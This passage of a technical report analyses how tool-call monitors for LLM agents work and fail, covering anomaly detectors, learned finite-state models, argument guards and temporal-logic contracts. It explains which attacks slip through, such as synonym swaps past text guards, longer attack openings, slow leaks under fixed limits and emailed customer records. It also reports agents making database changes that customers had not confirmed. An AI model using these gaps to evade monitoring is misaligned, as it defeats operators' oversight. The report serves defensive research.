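- **Drift:** the tasks shift gradually towards that other user's mix.
- **Hijack:** one or two tasks are replaced by runs that contain a prompt injection.

For every window of 20 calls, the detector computes how often each tool occurs, how varied its arguments are, and four statistics on the time between calls. It then measures how far the window is from normal with the Mahalanobis distance:

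D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − μ))

φ is the list of features for the current window and μ is their normal average. Σ records how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together, so a large change in a feature that always fluctuates adds little to the distance. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when data are scarce. One version of the detector learned μ and Σ from the user's earlier sessions, and another learned them during the current session.

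Shavit set each detector to flag 5% of normal calls, so flagging at random would also catch 5% of the affected ones. The detection rates were as follows:

| Baseline | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Current session so far | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Plan written from the request | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

The baselines of user behaviour did better than chance on splice and drift, but they missed most of the affected calls. They did poorly on hijacks, which averaged about two malicious calls per session, too few to change the statistics of a 20-call window by much. The plan caught most hijacked calls because the user's request didn't require them. It did worse on splice and drift because a new person at the keyboard makes new requests, and the calls fit those. Adding the plan's verdicts to the behavioural features lowered splice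 detection from 24.2% to 19.5%, although Shavit had hoped it would improve detection of a change of user.

A 5% false-alarm rate per call is high for sessions of this length, since it means two or three false flags in an average normal session. But a spliced session contains about 25 affected calls and would get roughly seven flags in total, so a rule based on the number of flags per session might work better than the table suggests. Such a rule would need its own test, because neighbouring windows share most of their calls and the flags therefore probably cluster.

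When Shavit shortened the sessions to about 20 calls, the detector that learned during the session performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. The support agent's sessions of three to five calls would be too short to fill even one window. The users were also artificial and their task mixes overlapped, so real users might be easier or harder to tell apart.

### Fixed limits and statistical screening in practice

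Aegis, the filter that Dang used for comparison, relies mainly on fixed rules. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the filter extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for risky patterns and applies the operator's policies. Its frequency check is a limit of 100 requests a minute for each agent, and another rule triggers on any payload above 5 KB sent to an external address. These limits work from the first day without training data, but they ignore what is normal for the particular agent, and data leaked slowly in small pieces stays below both. Dang measured a 12.8% attack success rate against Aegis in structured workflows.

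Yuan and colleagues leave approval thresholds based on an agent's history to future work, but the Aegis README describes a learned profile for each agent. Its nine dimensions include tools the agent has never used, bursts at three times its normal rate, and the length and structure of arguments. According to SourcePulse's *Aegis by Justin0504*, a third-party summary, this profile needs about 200 traces to become fully effective. Aegis uses "trace" for the record of a single call, so 200 traces would be only about four average Claude Code sessions. Four sessions may be enough to list an agent's common tools but are far too few to set reliable limits on session length.

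A statistical limit can identify an unusual session, but not whether anything is wrong with it. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview, uses a language model to judge that. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Fast statistical and machine-learning models screen the logs for outliers, a reasoning layer examines the flagged sessions and gives reasons for its conclusions, and a final layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The system analyses logs outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent, but a harmful call may already have run before a finding appears. Developers can use the findings to block later calls.

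Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent calls `list_inventory` repeatedly with different offsets until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The statistical layer flags the session for its call volume and repetition, and the language model then classifies it as systematic scraping, with a stated probability of 95%. A finite-state model that allows `list_inventory` to follow itself would accept the entire session. But a warehouse manager might have a good reason to make the same request, so the verdict also depends on who is asking.

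Screening saves tokens because the language model reads only a fraction of the sessions. Min and colleagues used a different kind of screen, made of short programs that each search for signs of one known behaviour. For the same token budget, their two-stage method found more confirmed cases than keyword filtering or having a language model read sessions directly. However, the language model never reads sessions that the screen doesn't flag. The four-call session in which the support agent emails a customer's record has ordinary counts, so a screen based on call volume and repetition would probably miss it.

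Google's service also requires logs that include prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. The overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so operators will have to measure them on their own sessions.

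## Learning a finite-state model from recorded sessions

The finite-state model captures the order of calls, which call counts and data-source sets ignore. The support agent's model was small enough to write by hand. For a larger agent, a program has to build the model from the traces, and it needs a rule for which unrecorded sequences to accept.

The model has to accept more than the recorded sequences. In 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found 1,730 different sequences of symbols, and 82% of the runs followed a sequence that no other run shared. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 82% of new runs would follow a sequence that hadn't been recorded, so a monitor that accepted only the recorded sequences would flag most new runs.

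### Why recordings alone can't identify the true model

If the longest series of searches in the support agent's recordings is five, the recordings fit both a rule that allows at most five searches in a row and a rule that allows any number. Collecting more sessions doesn't resolve this. A cautious learning program sets its limit at the longest series so far, so if the true rule has no limit, the program keeps raising its limit and never reaches the right rule. A less cautious program switches to "any number" at some point. If the true limit is eight, more recordings won't correct that error, because every session with at most eight searches in a row also fits the unlimited rule.

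Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) proved, as Cho and colleagues summarise it, that no method can identify finite-state models in general from positive examples alone, meaning sequences that the process produced. This holds even if the supply of examples is endless and the program can revise its answer after each one. A negative example, meaning a sequence known to be impossible or forbidden, would correct a program whose model allows too much. Logs contain no negative examples, since a sequence missing from them may be forbidden or just rare.

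Every learning method therefore needs an assumption about which histories it may treat as equivalent. Cho and colleagues try to recover the set of symbol pairs that occur next to each other, which is easier than recovering the agent's true rule and is possible with enough sessions.

The positive examples used for training can also include sessions that went badly. Cho and colleagues train on both successful and failed runs. For SWE-agent, a model learned from the successful runs alone has 9 states and 16 transitions, while one learned from the failed runs alone has 25 states and 60 transitions. The 16 extra states all come from rare variants in the labels for tool output, so they don't show that failed runs take different kinds of action. Dang trains only on sessions that somebody has verified as benign, which is better for a security monitor as long as "benign" doesn't mean "successful".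 The baseline should include sessions in which the agent harmlessly failed to find an answer and exclude any in which it leaked a file, even if it also closed the ticket.

### Building the last-call model

Cho and colleagues' method, which produces what can be called a last-call model, has three steps. The program first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, where sessions share a path for as long as their calls are the same. The support agent's 100 sessions give this tree, with the number of sessions in brackets:

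```
start
├─ read_ticket (90)
│  ├─ write_summary (60)
│  │  └─ send_email (60)
│  │     └─ close_ticket (60)
│  └─ search_kb (30)
│     └─ write_summary (30)
│        └─ send_email (30)
│           └─ close_ticket (30)
└─ read_customer_record (10)
   └─ write_summary (10)
      └─ close_ticket (10)
```

The tree has 12 states, including the start. It accepts the three recorded sequences and their beginnings, so it doesn't generalise at all.

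Next, the program merges all states that end in the same call. The three `write_summary` states become one, as do the two `send_email` states and the three `close_ticket` states, which leaves seven states in total. The tree's 11 branches become 9 transitions, and the program adds up the counts of branches that now coincide. For example, `send_email` follows `write_summary` 60 times on one branch and 30 times on another, so the merged transition's count is 90. This gives the table of transitions at the start of the report.

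Merging never removes a path, so at this stage the model still accepts every training session. It always has one state per symbol, plus a start state. The order in which the program reads the logs doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the counts of adjacent pairs. In the paper's abstract on the ICML site, Cho and colleagues call the model "provably minimal", but in the full paper they claim only that it is compact. Only the weaker claim is correct, because in the support agent's model, `search_kb` and `read_customer_record` can each be followed only by `write_summary`, so a model that merged these two states would accept the same sequences with six states.

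The last step removes transitions that occur exactly once, unless the transition is the only way out of its state. All the support agent's transitions occur at least ten times, so none are removed. Suppose the operator adds one session in which the agent searches twice before writing its summary. The transition from `search_kb` to itself occurs once, and `search_kb` has another outgoing transition, so the program deletes it. The new session then deviates from the model even though it was in the training data. Only two of the session's six calls can be replayed before the missing transition, so its replay fitness is 0.33.

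The filter counts occurrences rather than sessions. If the agent had searched three times in a row in that session, the search-to-search transition would have a count of two and would stay in the model. A single odd session can thus change the model if it contains the same unusual transition twice. A safer filter would require the transition to appear in at least two different sessions.

### What the merge lets through

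The seven-state model accepts six complete sequences that end in `close_ticket`, because there are three ways to reach `write_summary` and two ways to continue from it, with or without an email. The operator recorded three of the six. Two of the others close a ticket without replying to the customer, which is poor service but probably not a security problem. The sixth is `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket`. The model accepts it, as the first example showed, because each adjacent pair occurred somewhere in the recordings. In the prefix tree, the summary of a customer's record had its own state, which only `close_ticket` could follow. The merge combined that state with those for ticket summaries.

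Cho and colleagues tested how permissive their models were by shuffling the symbols in real traces. The models rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces, but this test is easy because user messages alternate with other symbols in the SWE-agent data. A random shuffle almost always puts two user messages side by side, which alone would make the model reject the trace.

Smaller changes are more informative. When the researchers deleted a single symbol from each trace, the model for a simulated telecom support agent rejected only 61% of the traces, while the model for one of the coding datasets rejected 98%. A missing step is hard to detect if the calls before and after it sometimes occur next to each other in normal sessions. This matters to operators who want to know whether the agent skipped an approval or identity check.

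The last-call model also discards information that would help predict the next call. Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its previous action, partly because looking back three symbols instead of two lowered uncertainty in the SWE-agent data only from 0.80 to 0.79 bits. But every second symbol is a user message, so the third symbol back is another user message and the comparison doesn't test whether an older action helps. In the same paper, a small neural network with a context of up to 50 symbols reduced uncertainty to 0.51 bits per symbol, compared with 1.07 for the last-call model. The two tests divided the data differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that older calls also help predict the next one.

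### Other rules for merging states

Several older algorithms also start from a prefix tree but merge it by different rules. Cho and colleagues ran them on the same data. For four of their datasets, each cell in the table gives the number of states and the replay fitness on runs not used for training.

| Dataset | Last-call | Alergia | k-Tails, k = 1 | k-Tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
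| SWE-agent (software repair) | 25 / 0.999 | 35 / 0.999 | 75 / 0.996 | 333 / 0.971 | 59,510 / 0.646 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 25 / 1.000 | 149 / 1.000 | 25 / 1.000 | 164 / 1.000 | 382 / 1.000 |
| Airline support | 18 / 1.000 | 23 / 0.999 | 38 / 0.973 | 732 / 0.773 | 6,506 / 0.844 |
| Telecom support | 43 / 1.000 | 75 / 0.999 | 211 / 0.930 | timed out | 63,897 / 0.491 |

RPNI merges two states unless the merged model would accept a known negative example. Without negative examples, nothing prevents a merge, so the textbook algorithm would end up with one state that accepts everything. A related algorithm, EDSM, produced such a model in the comparison. Cho and colleagues' version of RPNI instead treated the lack of negative examples as a reason not to merge, and it usually ran into a 120-second time limit, so it kept most of the prefix tree. Its huge state counts therefore reflect this implementation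 and its time limit, and they don't show how RPNI would perform with a set of forbidden sequences to learn from.

k-Tails merges states that allow the same next k calls. In the support agent's tree, only `write_summary` can follow `search_kb` or `read_customer_record`. With k = 1, the textbook version merges those two states, and the emailed customer record passes. With k = 2, it compares the next two calls and keeps the states apart, because `send_email` follows the summary in one case and `close_ticket` in the other. The resulting model has seven states, the same number as the last-call model, but it accepts only the three recorded sequences. So the number of states doesn't show how strict a model is. The strictness has a cost on longer and more varied sessions. For the airline agent, replay fitness dropped to 0.773 at k = 2, which means that on average the model lost track of a new run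 about three-quarters of the way through.

Alergia merges states if the calls that follow them occur at similar rates. It uses the Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far observed rates are likely to stray by chance. Two states pass the test for a given call if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two states, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the call followed, and ε sets the strictness of the test. Cho and colleagues used ε = 0.005. In the support agent's tree, an email follows all 60 summaries written straight after reading a ticket and none of the 10 summaries of customer records. The difference in rates is 1, which exceeds the limit of about 0.77, so Alergia keeps the states separate and rejects the emailed record. If only four summaries of customer records had been recorded, the limit would be about 1.09, and Alergia would merge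 the states and accept the email, because four sessions are too few to rule out chance.

Cho and colleagues prefer the last-call model because it matches Alergia's replay fitness with the same number of states or fewer. Fewer states mean more visits to each one, which gives better estimates of how often each call follows. This advantage showed up in predicting task failure, where the last-call model did better than Alergia with the same features and classifier on eight of nine datasets by their count, including an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.748 for the telecom agent. But replay fitness doesn't penalise a model for accepting too many sequences, and the researchers didn't run their shuffling test on Alergia or k-Tails. An operator who wants to block harmful sequences may need the distinctions that Alergia's additional states make.

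### States that include earlier calls

Praetor, Dang's system, doesn't merge a tree. It specifies in advance how much history each state holds. A state consists of the current tool and up to w tools that came before it:

sⱼ = (tⱼ, (tⱼ₋w, …, tⱼ₋₁))

The list of earlier tools is shorter near the start of a session. The profiler, the program that builds the model, goes through each trace, creates a state for every new combination and records a transition between consecutive states. The model is deterministic because the current state and the next tool determine the next state: the profiler adds the current tool to the list and drops the oldest one if the list is full. With w = 0, the model would have the same states as the last-call model.

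A window of one is enough to catch the emailed customer record. The support agent's model now has three `write_summary` states: one after `read_ticket`, one after `search_kb` and one after `read_customer_record`. In the recordings, only `close_ticket` follows a summary written right after `read_customer_record`, so the model rejects `send_email` there. The model has ten states instead of seven and accepts only the three recorded sequences.

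The window w must be at least as long as the number of calls between a sensitive action and the later action that it makes risky. Suppose the agent sometimes searches the knowledge base before it updates a customer's file, so that `read_customer_record`, `search_kb`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket` is a normal session. With w = 1, the state after `write_summary` includes the search but not the customer record. The model would then allow an email, because the agent normally sends one after a search and a summary when it answers a ticket. With w = 2, the state still includes the record and the model rejects the email. No fixed window is long enough if the agent can make any number of harmless calls between the two actions. A separate marker for "has read a customer record" would cover any gap, but an operator would have to define it by hand.

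A longer window also lets the model reject some repeated calls, but it doesn't replace the limit on call counts. At Dang's default of w = 3, a model trained on sessions with at most two searches in a row rejects a third search. If enough recorded sessions contain five in a row, the model gains a state for "search after three searches" with a transition back to itself, which allows any number of further searches.

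The number of possible states grows quickly. With 15 tools and w = 3, there are up to 15⁴ = 50,625. The model for Dang's customer-service agent had 450 states and 620 transitions after training on 500 sessions. The model for a research agent with 64 tools had 1,120 states after the same number of sessions, more than two per session, so many states were probably visited only a few times.

### Argument guards

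Each transition in Praetor also has an argument guard, which the profiler learns from the values recorded on that transition. The same tool can therefore have different limits at different points in a session. The guard depends on the type of argument:

- **Numbers:** the guard accepts the recorded range, extended at each end by 5% of the end value. If recorded refunds run from 20 to 80, it accepts 19 to 84.
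- **Categories:** the guard accepts only values that appear in the recordings.
- **Text:** a small language model converts each recorded string into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The guard stores the average direction of these lists and the largest distance of any recorded string from it, measured as cosine distance, plus 0.05. It accepts new text within that radius.

The text guard measures similarity of meaning, which doesn't show that an argument is safe. Two file paths can look alike even though only one leads to confidential data. Dang also found that replacing words with synonyms got past the guard 18% of the time. Praetor therefore requires an exact match with a recorded value for arguments whose names match a list of sensitive patterns, such as `*_path`. The operator has to keep that list complete.

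A single unusual message in the recordings can make a guard too loose for all later messages on that transition, because the largest distance sets the radius. An unusually large or small number can loosen a numeric guard in the same way.

Identifiers cause the opposite problem. The support agent reads a different ticket each time, so a categorical guard on the ticket number would reject every new ticket. If the recorded tickets run up to 10,100, a numerical guard would work at first but start rejecting tickets above 10,605. It makes more sense to check the format of such arguments, or whether the number matches the ticket that started the session.

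Praetor's guards cannot make that second check because they compare a value with past values, not with other values in the same session. For example, an email's recipient is correct if the address belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, but a guard trained on earlier addresses can only check whether the new address matches or resembles one of them.

### Removing rare states

The profiler removes states with too little data for reliable guards. Following Dang's rule, it deletes any state with fewer than θ recorded outgoing transitions (θ = 3 by default), along with every transition into or out of that state. These deletions can push other states below the threshold, so the profiler repeats the step until no state is below it. It then removes any states that a session can no longer reach from the start.

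Applied literally, this rule would delete every state in the support agent's model except the start state, which it protects. No call follows `close_ticket`, so the `close_ticket` states have no outgoing transitions and the profiler would delete them. The `send_email` states would then lose their only continuations and be deleted too, followed by the `write_summary` states and so on back to the start. The gateway would then block the first call of every session. In general, a state other than the start could survive only if it belonged to a loop with enough recorded transitions or led into such a loop often enough. Dang reports a working model with 450 states, so his program presumably does something different.

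The simplest fix is to count the end of a session as an outgoing transition. The final state of the 60 basic ticket sessions then has a count of 60 and stays in the model. This is equivalent to counting visits, since every visit to a state leads either to another call or to the end of the session. It also records where sessions normally end. Exempting all final states from the rule would also stop the chain of deletions, but it would keep endings that occurred only once.

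Even with this repair, the threshold doesn't guarantee reliable guards, because it applies to all the transitions out of a state together, while each guard belongs to one transition. If `send_email` follows a state 60 times and `issue_refund` follows it once, the state passes the threshold. The guard on `issue_refund` is then learned from a single refund amount, unless the refund leads to a state that is too rare to keep. A second threshold for individual transitions would prevent this.

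Removing rare states has more effect when the window is long. Suppose two of the support agent's sessions contain a second search. The last-call model records the transition from `search_kb` to itself twice and keeps it. With w = 3, the second search has its own state with only two visits, so the profiler deletes that state and the gateway blocks the next support session that searches twice.

### How long the window should be

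Dang tested windows of one to five calls with θ = 3. The targeted attacks in the table were designed to exploit filters that ignore call order. The wider set covers five families of attack.

| Window (w) | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Wider set of attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% | not reported |
| 2 | 45% | 8.5% | not reported |
| 3 | 0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
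| 4 | not reported | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | not reported | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Dang concludes that three is the best setting for agents with structured workflows. The results show the expected trade-off, but the 0% is less impressive than it looks. Each targeted attack opens with three normal calls and then takes a harmful action. With w = 3, the state after the third call contains the whole session so far, and its short list of earlier tools shows that the session has just begun. The model therefore accepts a fourth call only if a recorded session began with the same four calls, so any attack with a new fourth call must fail. With w = 2, the same three calls could also have occurred in the middle of a longer session, followed by the harmful tool, which would explain why some attacks still succeeded.

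An attack with a longer opening could get past a window of three in the same way. The test would have been more informative if Dang had varied the length of the opening. The wider set of attacks is better evidence that lengthening the window from one call to three helps, and it shows almost no benefit beyond three.

The figures for legitimate tasks are uncertain. The 2.0% comes from two failures in 100 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, so the increase to 3.2% could be chance. The 3.2% and 7.1% cannot be shares of 100 sessions, so they presumably come from a larger set or an average over several runs. An increase with window length is still plausible, because longer windows spread the same recordings over more states.

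For the support agent, w = 3 would be too strict. Its sessions have at most five calls, so the model would have 12 states and just reproduce the prefix tree. A window of one is enough to separate the emailed customer record from normal ticket replies. It makes sense to start with the shortest window that separates known harmful sequences from normal ones, and lengthen it only if held-out normal sessions still pass.

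### Treating different orders as the same

Long windows work badly when the order of some calls doesn't matter. The clinic agent in Liu and colleagues' study reads a list of symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each department. With 18 departments, it could consult one, two or three different ones in 5,220 orders. Even for a last-call model, the training sessions would have to include all 306 ordered pairs of departments before the model accepted every order.

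The TraceAegis system deals with this by assigning each tool a level. A tool's initial level is its earliest position in any recorded session. The system then lowers levels where necessary, so that from one call to the next in each session, the level either stays the same or rises by one. Whenever it changes a tool's level, it checks the other sessions that contain that tool.

For the patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, orthopaedics comes third in some sessions and psychiatry in others, so both tools get level 3. TraceAegis then splits each session into shorter paths with one tool from each level:

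- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

Sessions with either order produce the same two paths. In total, the 5,220 orders reduce to 18 paths. A new session passes the structural check if all its paths have appeared before, even if it combines departments that no earlier patient visited together.

The paper defines two tools as interchangeable only if they share a level and the recordings contain both orders, but the published algorithm for splitting sessions uses only levels. That works for the clinic agent, whose sessions all begin with the same steps, but not for the support agent. `close_ticket` comes third in the file updates and `send_email` comes third in the basic ticket sessions, so both get level 3 even though no recorded session closes the ticket before sending the email. TraceAegis would accept a session that closes the ticket first.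 It would still flag the session that emails a customer record, because the path from `read_customer_record` through `write_summary` to `send_email` is new. An operator who uses this method should add the check for both orders or review the levels by hand.

Even with that check, odd sessions in the recordings would still be able to distort the model, because by design new data can add relations between tools but never remove them. If one faulty session reverses two steps whose order matters, TraceAegis will accept either order until somebody removes that session and rebuilds the model.

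After the structural check, TraceAegis compares the content of the calls. A language model reads each recorded path and writes a rule that links its conditions to its outcome, such as knee pain leading to an orthopaedic referral. It then combines similar rules, so that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics. A language model checks whether the details of each new session fit the rules. This can catch an agent sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the sequence of tools is familiar. Praetor's guards would probably miss that mistake, because each value is normal on its own. Using a language model makes this part of the check slower and less predictable than a table lookup.

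Splitting sessions into paths also made the rules better. In tests on the clinic agent, removing the levels reduced the F1 score from 0.948 to 0.499 with one language model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. In an example from the paper, the version without levels mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one rule and left out part of the oncology visit. Much of the drop may come from giving the language model longer and more complex paths to summarise, so it doesn't show how much ignoring order helps by itself.

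## Writing the expected pattern by hand

A learned model can only contain what the agent did in recorded sessions, but operators often know some of the rules already. If company policy says that a customer must confirm a refund, the operator can write that rule directly instead of learning it from recordings. Writing rules by hand is also the only option for a new agent with no recorded sessions, and it helps with legitimate behaviour so rare that recordings may miss it. If the agent reports suspected fraud in one session out of a thousand, the operator would need about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing even one report, but could add the transition by hand in a minute.

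### What has been seen and what is allowed

A learned model tests whether a session resembles earlier ones, while a written rule tests whether the session is permitted. Suppose the support agent's company decides that the agent may open a customer's record only after reading a ticket. Sessions can then differ in both respects:

| Session | In the 100 recordings | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
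| `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | yes (60) | yes |
| `read_ticket`, `search_kb`, `search_kb`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | no | yes |
| `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket` | yes (10) | no |
| `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | no | no |

The repeated search in the second row would cause a false alarm in a learned model. The third row shows a bad habit that became part of the baseline because nobody checked the recordings against the policy.

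The two approaches also treat unfamiliar calls differently. A learned model treats any transition it doesn't contain as a deviation, while a written rule restricts only the calls it names. An agent could obey the rule above and still email every customer. Written rules let the agent choose its own route, but they can't catch a danger that nobody thought of. Process mining has used such rules since DECLARE, a 2007 framework on which *AgentLTL* builds.

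### One rule as a machine and as a formula

Take the rule that a customer must confirm before any refund. The customer's "yes" is a message rather than a tool call, so the operator first has to add a symbol for it to the trace, here `confirm`. Three states are then enough:

| Current state | `confirm` | `issue_refund` | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | confirmed | violated | waiting |
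| confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Each session starts in "waiting" and breaks the rule if it reaches "violated". A session without a refund therefore passes. The next two sessions contain the same symbols in a different order:

| Step | Conforming session | New state | Violating session | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_order` | waiting | `read_order` | waiting |
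| 2 | `confirm` | confirmed | `issue_refund` | violated |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | confirmed | `confirm` | violated |
| 4 | `close_ticket` | confirmed | `close_ticket` | violated |

Both sessions end with a paid refund and a closed ticket, so a test of the final result can't distinguish them.

The same rule can be written in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every remaining step, F φ that it holds at some remaining step, and X φ that it holds at the next one. The formula φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ eventually happens and φ holds at every step before it. Weak until, written W, is also true if ψ never happens, provided that φ holds to the end. The confirmation rule is then:

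¬issue_refund W confirm

In the conforming session, `confirm` comes at step 2 and no refund precedes it. In the violating session, the refund at step 2 comes before the first `confirm`, so the formula is false whatever happens next.

Software can convert any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite-state model that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. ContrAgent, the system in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), uses this conversion. One of the paper's example rules, that a refund must come after a policy check, has the same form as the confirmation rule.

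Some rules can't justify blocking a call. For example, "Every refund must eventually be followed by a receipt", or G(issue_refund → F send_receipt), is unfulfilled right after the refund, but the agent can still send the receipt. ContrAgent therefore blocks a call only if it would permanently violate a rule, and at the end of the session it reminds the agent of any obligations still pending.

### Enforcing confirmation on airline bookings

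Sikaroudi (2026) tested a very similar rule in Concordat, a Python library in which the developer assigns each tool to certain states. At every turn, the model receives only the tools available in the current state, and the library rejects any other call before it can take effect. Praetor instead lets the model choose from all its tools and blocks bad choices afterwards.

The test used the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the agent. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to the database. Sikaroudi's protocol has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and tools that change the database are available only in "confirmed". A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" leads to "confirmed", and any other leads back to "chatting". The protocol needs no "violated" state because the library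 prevents the violation.

With cooperative customers, the standard tau-bench agent never broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to respond to the first confirmation request with impatience instead of a "yes":

| Language model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
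| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are unsurprising because the library and the scoring use the same test for a "yes", so the standard agent's results are more informative. In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and tau-bench still gave 8 of those tasks full marks because the database ended up correct.

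The difference in tasks passed could be chance for either model, but the samples are too small to rule out that Concordat modestly lowers the pass rate. Of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, 11 ended with the Concordat agent handing an impatient customer to a human. Sikaroudi then told the agent to restate the change and ask again. In the gpt-4.1 test, which included that instruction, the Concordat agent made fewer handovers than the standard agent, 7 against 11, but because the model had also changed, it is hard to tell whether the instruction was the reason.

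Checking for a keyword is a crude test of consent, since "yes, but not that one" would pass. The protocol also allows every database-changing tool after a "yes", including tools for changes the agent never described. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button. If the button recorded the order and the amount, an argument guard could compare both with those in the refund call.

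### Describing a whole task

A developer can also write out every acceptable way to do a task. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, do this for test tasks such as watering a plant with a farm robot. Each task has its own finite-state model, whose symbols include the arguments, so watering plant A and watering plant B are different actions. A call without a defined transition counts as harmful and leaves the state unchanged. CORE drops calls that are allowed but don't change the state before it calculates most of its five measures:

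| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Path correctness | 1 − 2L/(m + n + L), where L is the number of edits that turn the agent's m calls into the closest valid path of n calls |
| Path correctness with order | average of path correctness and a score for how well the order of shared calls agrees |
| Prefix criticality | 1 minus the weighted share of harmful calls, with more weight on early ones |
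| Harmful-call rate | harmful calls divided by all calls that remain |
| Efficiency | length of a valid path divided by all calls made |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent should send a message once but sends it three times. Two of the three calls count as harmful, and efficiency is 1/3. The formula gives a path correctness of 0.33, but the paper reports 0.50, so the examples are worth recalculating before adopting these measures.

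Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small language models in simulated settings such as smart homes and legal compliance, and compared the results with those of an existing method that looks at the final state. In the legal tasks, agents always reached the correct final state, but their average path correctness was only 0.41. Some skipped a required check and went straight to enforcement.

The harmful-call rate should be read cautiously. It counts a duplicate message the same as an unsafe movement of a robot arm, because the finite-state model defines neither. An agent can also lower its rate by making few calls. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the fewest harmful calls, 0.72 per run, largely because it stopped after about two calls.

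### Rules over typed calls

Rules are easier to reuse across tasks than complete paths. In *AgentLTL*, a rule can refer to a call's name, arguments, result and position, so it can compare values within a session, which Praetor's guards can't do. For example, one rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A similar rule could require every refunded order number to come from an earlier lookup. The rule about answers has a loophole, because a refusal contains no identifiers and passes automatically.

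The compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. Rules about the overall order of calls have the highest weight, 4, and rules about exact arguments have the lowest, 1, so that one arithmetic mistake doesn't lower the score too much. Seven language models worked through twelve kinds of procedure with artificial arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In the baseline setting, the software used the rules only to score finished runs. In "block-and-warn", the software blocked a bad call but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", repeated violations of one rule ended the run.

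Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the other two, which had done well without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 0.596 to 0.867. Soft-block gave the lowest of the three scores for three models, because a stopped run can't recover. The paper's text gives the number as four, but its table shows three.

However, these rules came from one correct run of each task, so they may still reject a correct order just because it wasn't seen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of baseline runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Some of the gap comes from skipped or combined steps, but some may come from harmless reordering.

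### Assumptions and guarantees

An agent can also break a rule because something around it failed. ContrAgent's rules are assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about what the environment must provide, such as a policy service returning valid authorisation data, with a guarantee about what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. Each part becomes its own finite-state model, so a report can show whether the service or the agent was at fault. Counters outside these models handle limits such as "at most two transfers", which keeps the number of states small.

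Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures. The agent used gemini-2.5-flash and did 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
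| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

These are strong results, but the contracts came from the benchmark's own structured procedures, so the system did not have to interpret prose, which is the hardest part of the job. In a second test, the researchers replayed 5,435 unsafe traces from 23 language models, and the contracts caught only about 75%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses almost entirely to missing rules. For gemini-2.5-flash alone, the contracts caught 54.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. False alarms were rare in the replay, occurring in less than 1% of safe traces for 19 of the 23 models.

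Including a trivial rule can also distort the results. Xiao and colleagues scored Claude 3.7 on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, by the share of tasks it completed correctly in all four attempts without a violation. The score was 0% in all three domains, mainly because the model often wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%.

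### From policy text to rules

Most policies exist only as prose, and small misreadings can change a rule's meaning:

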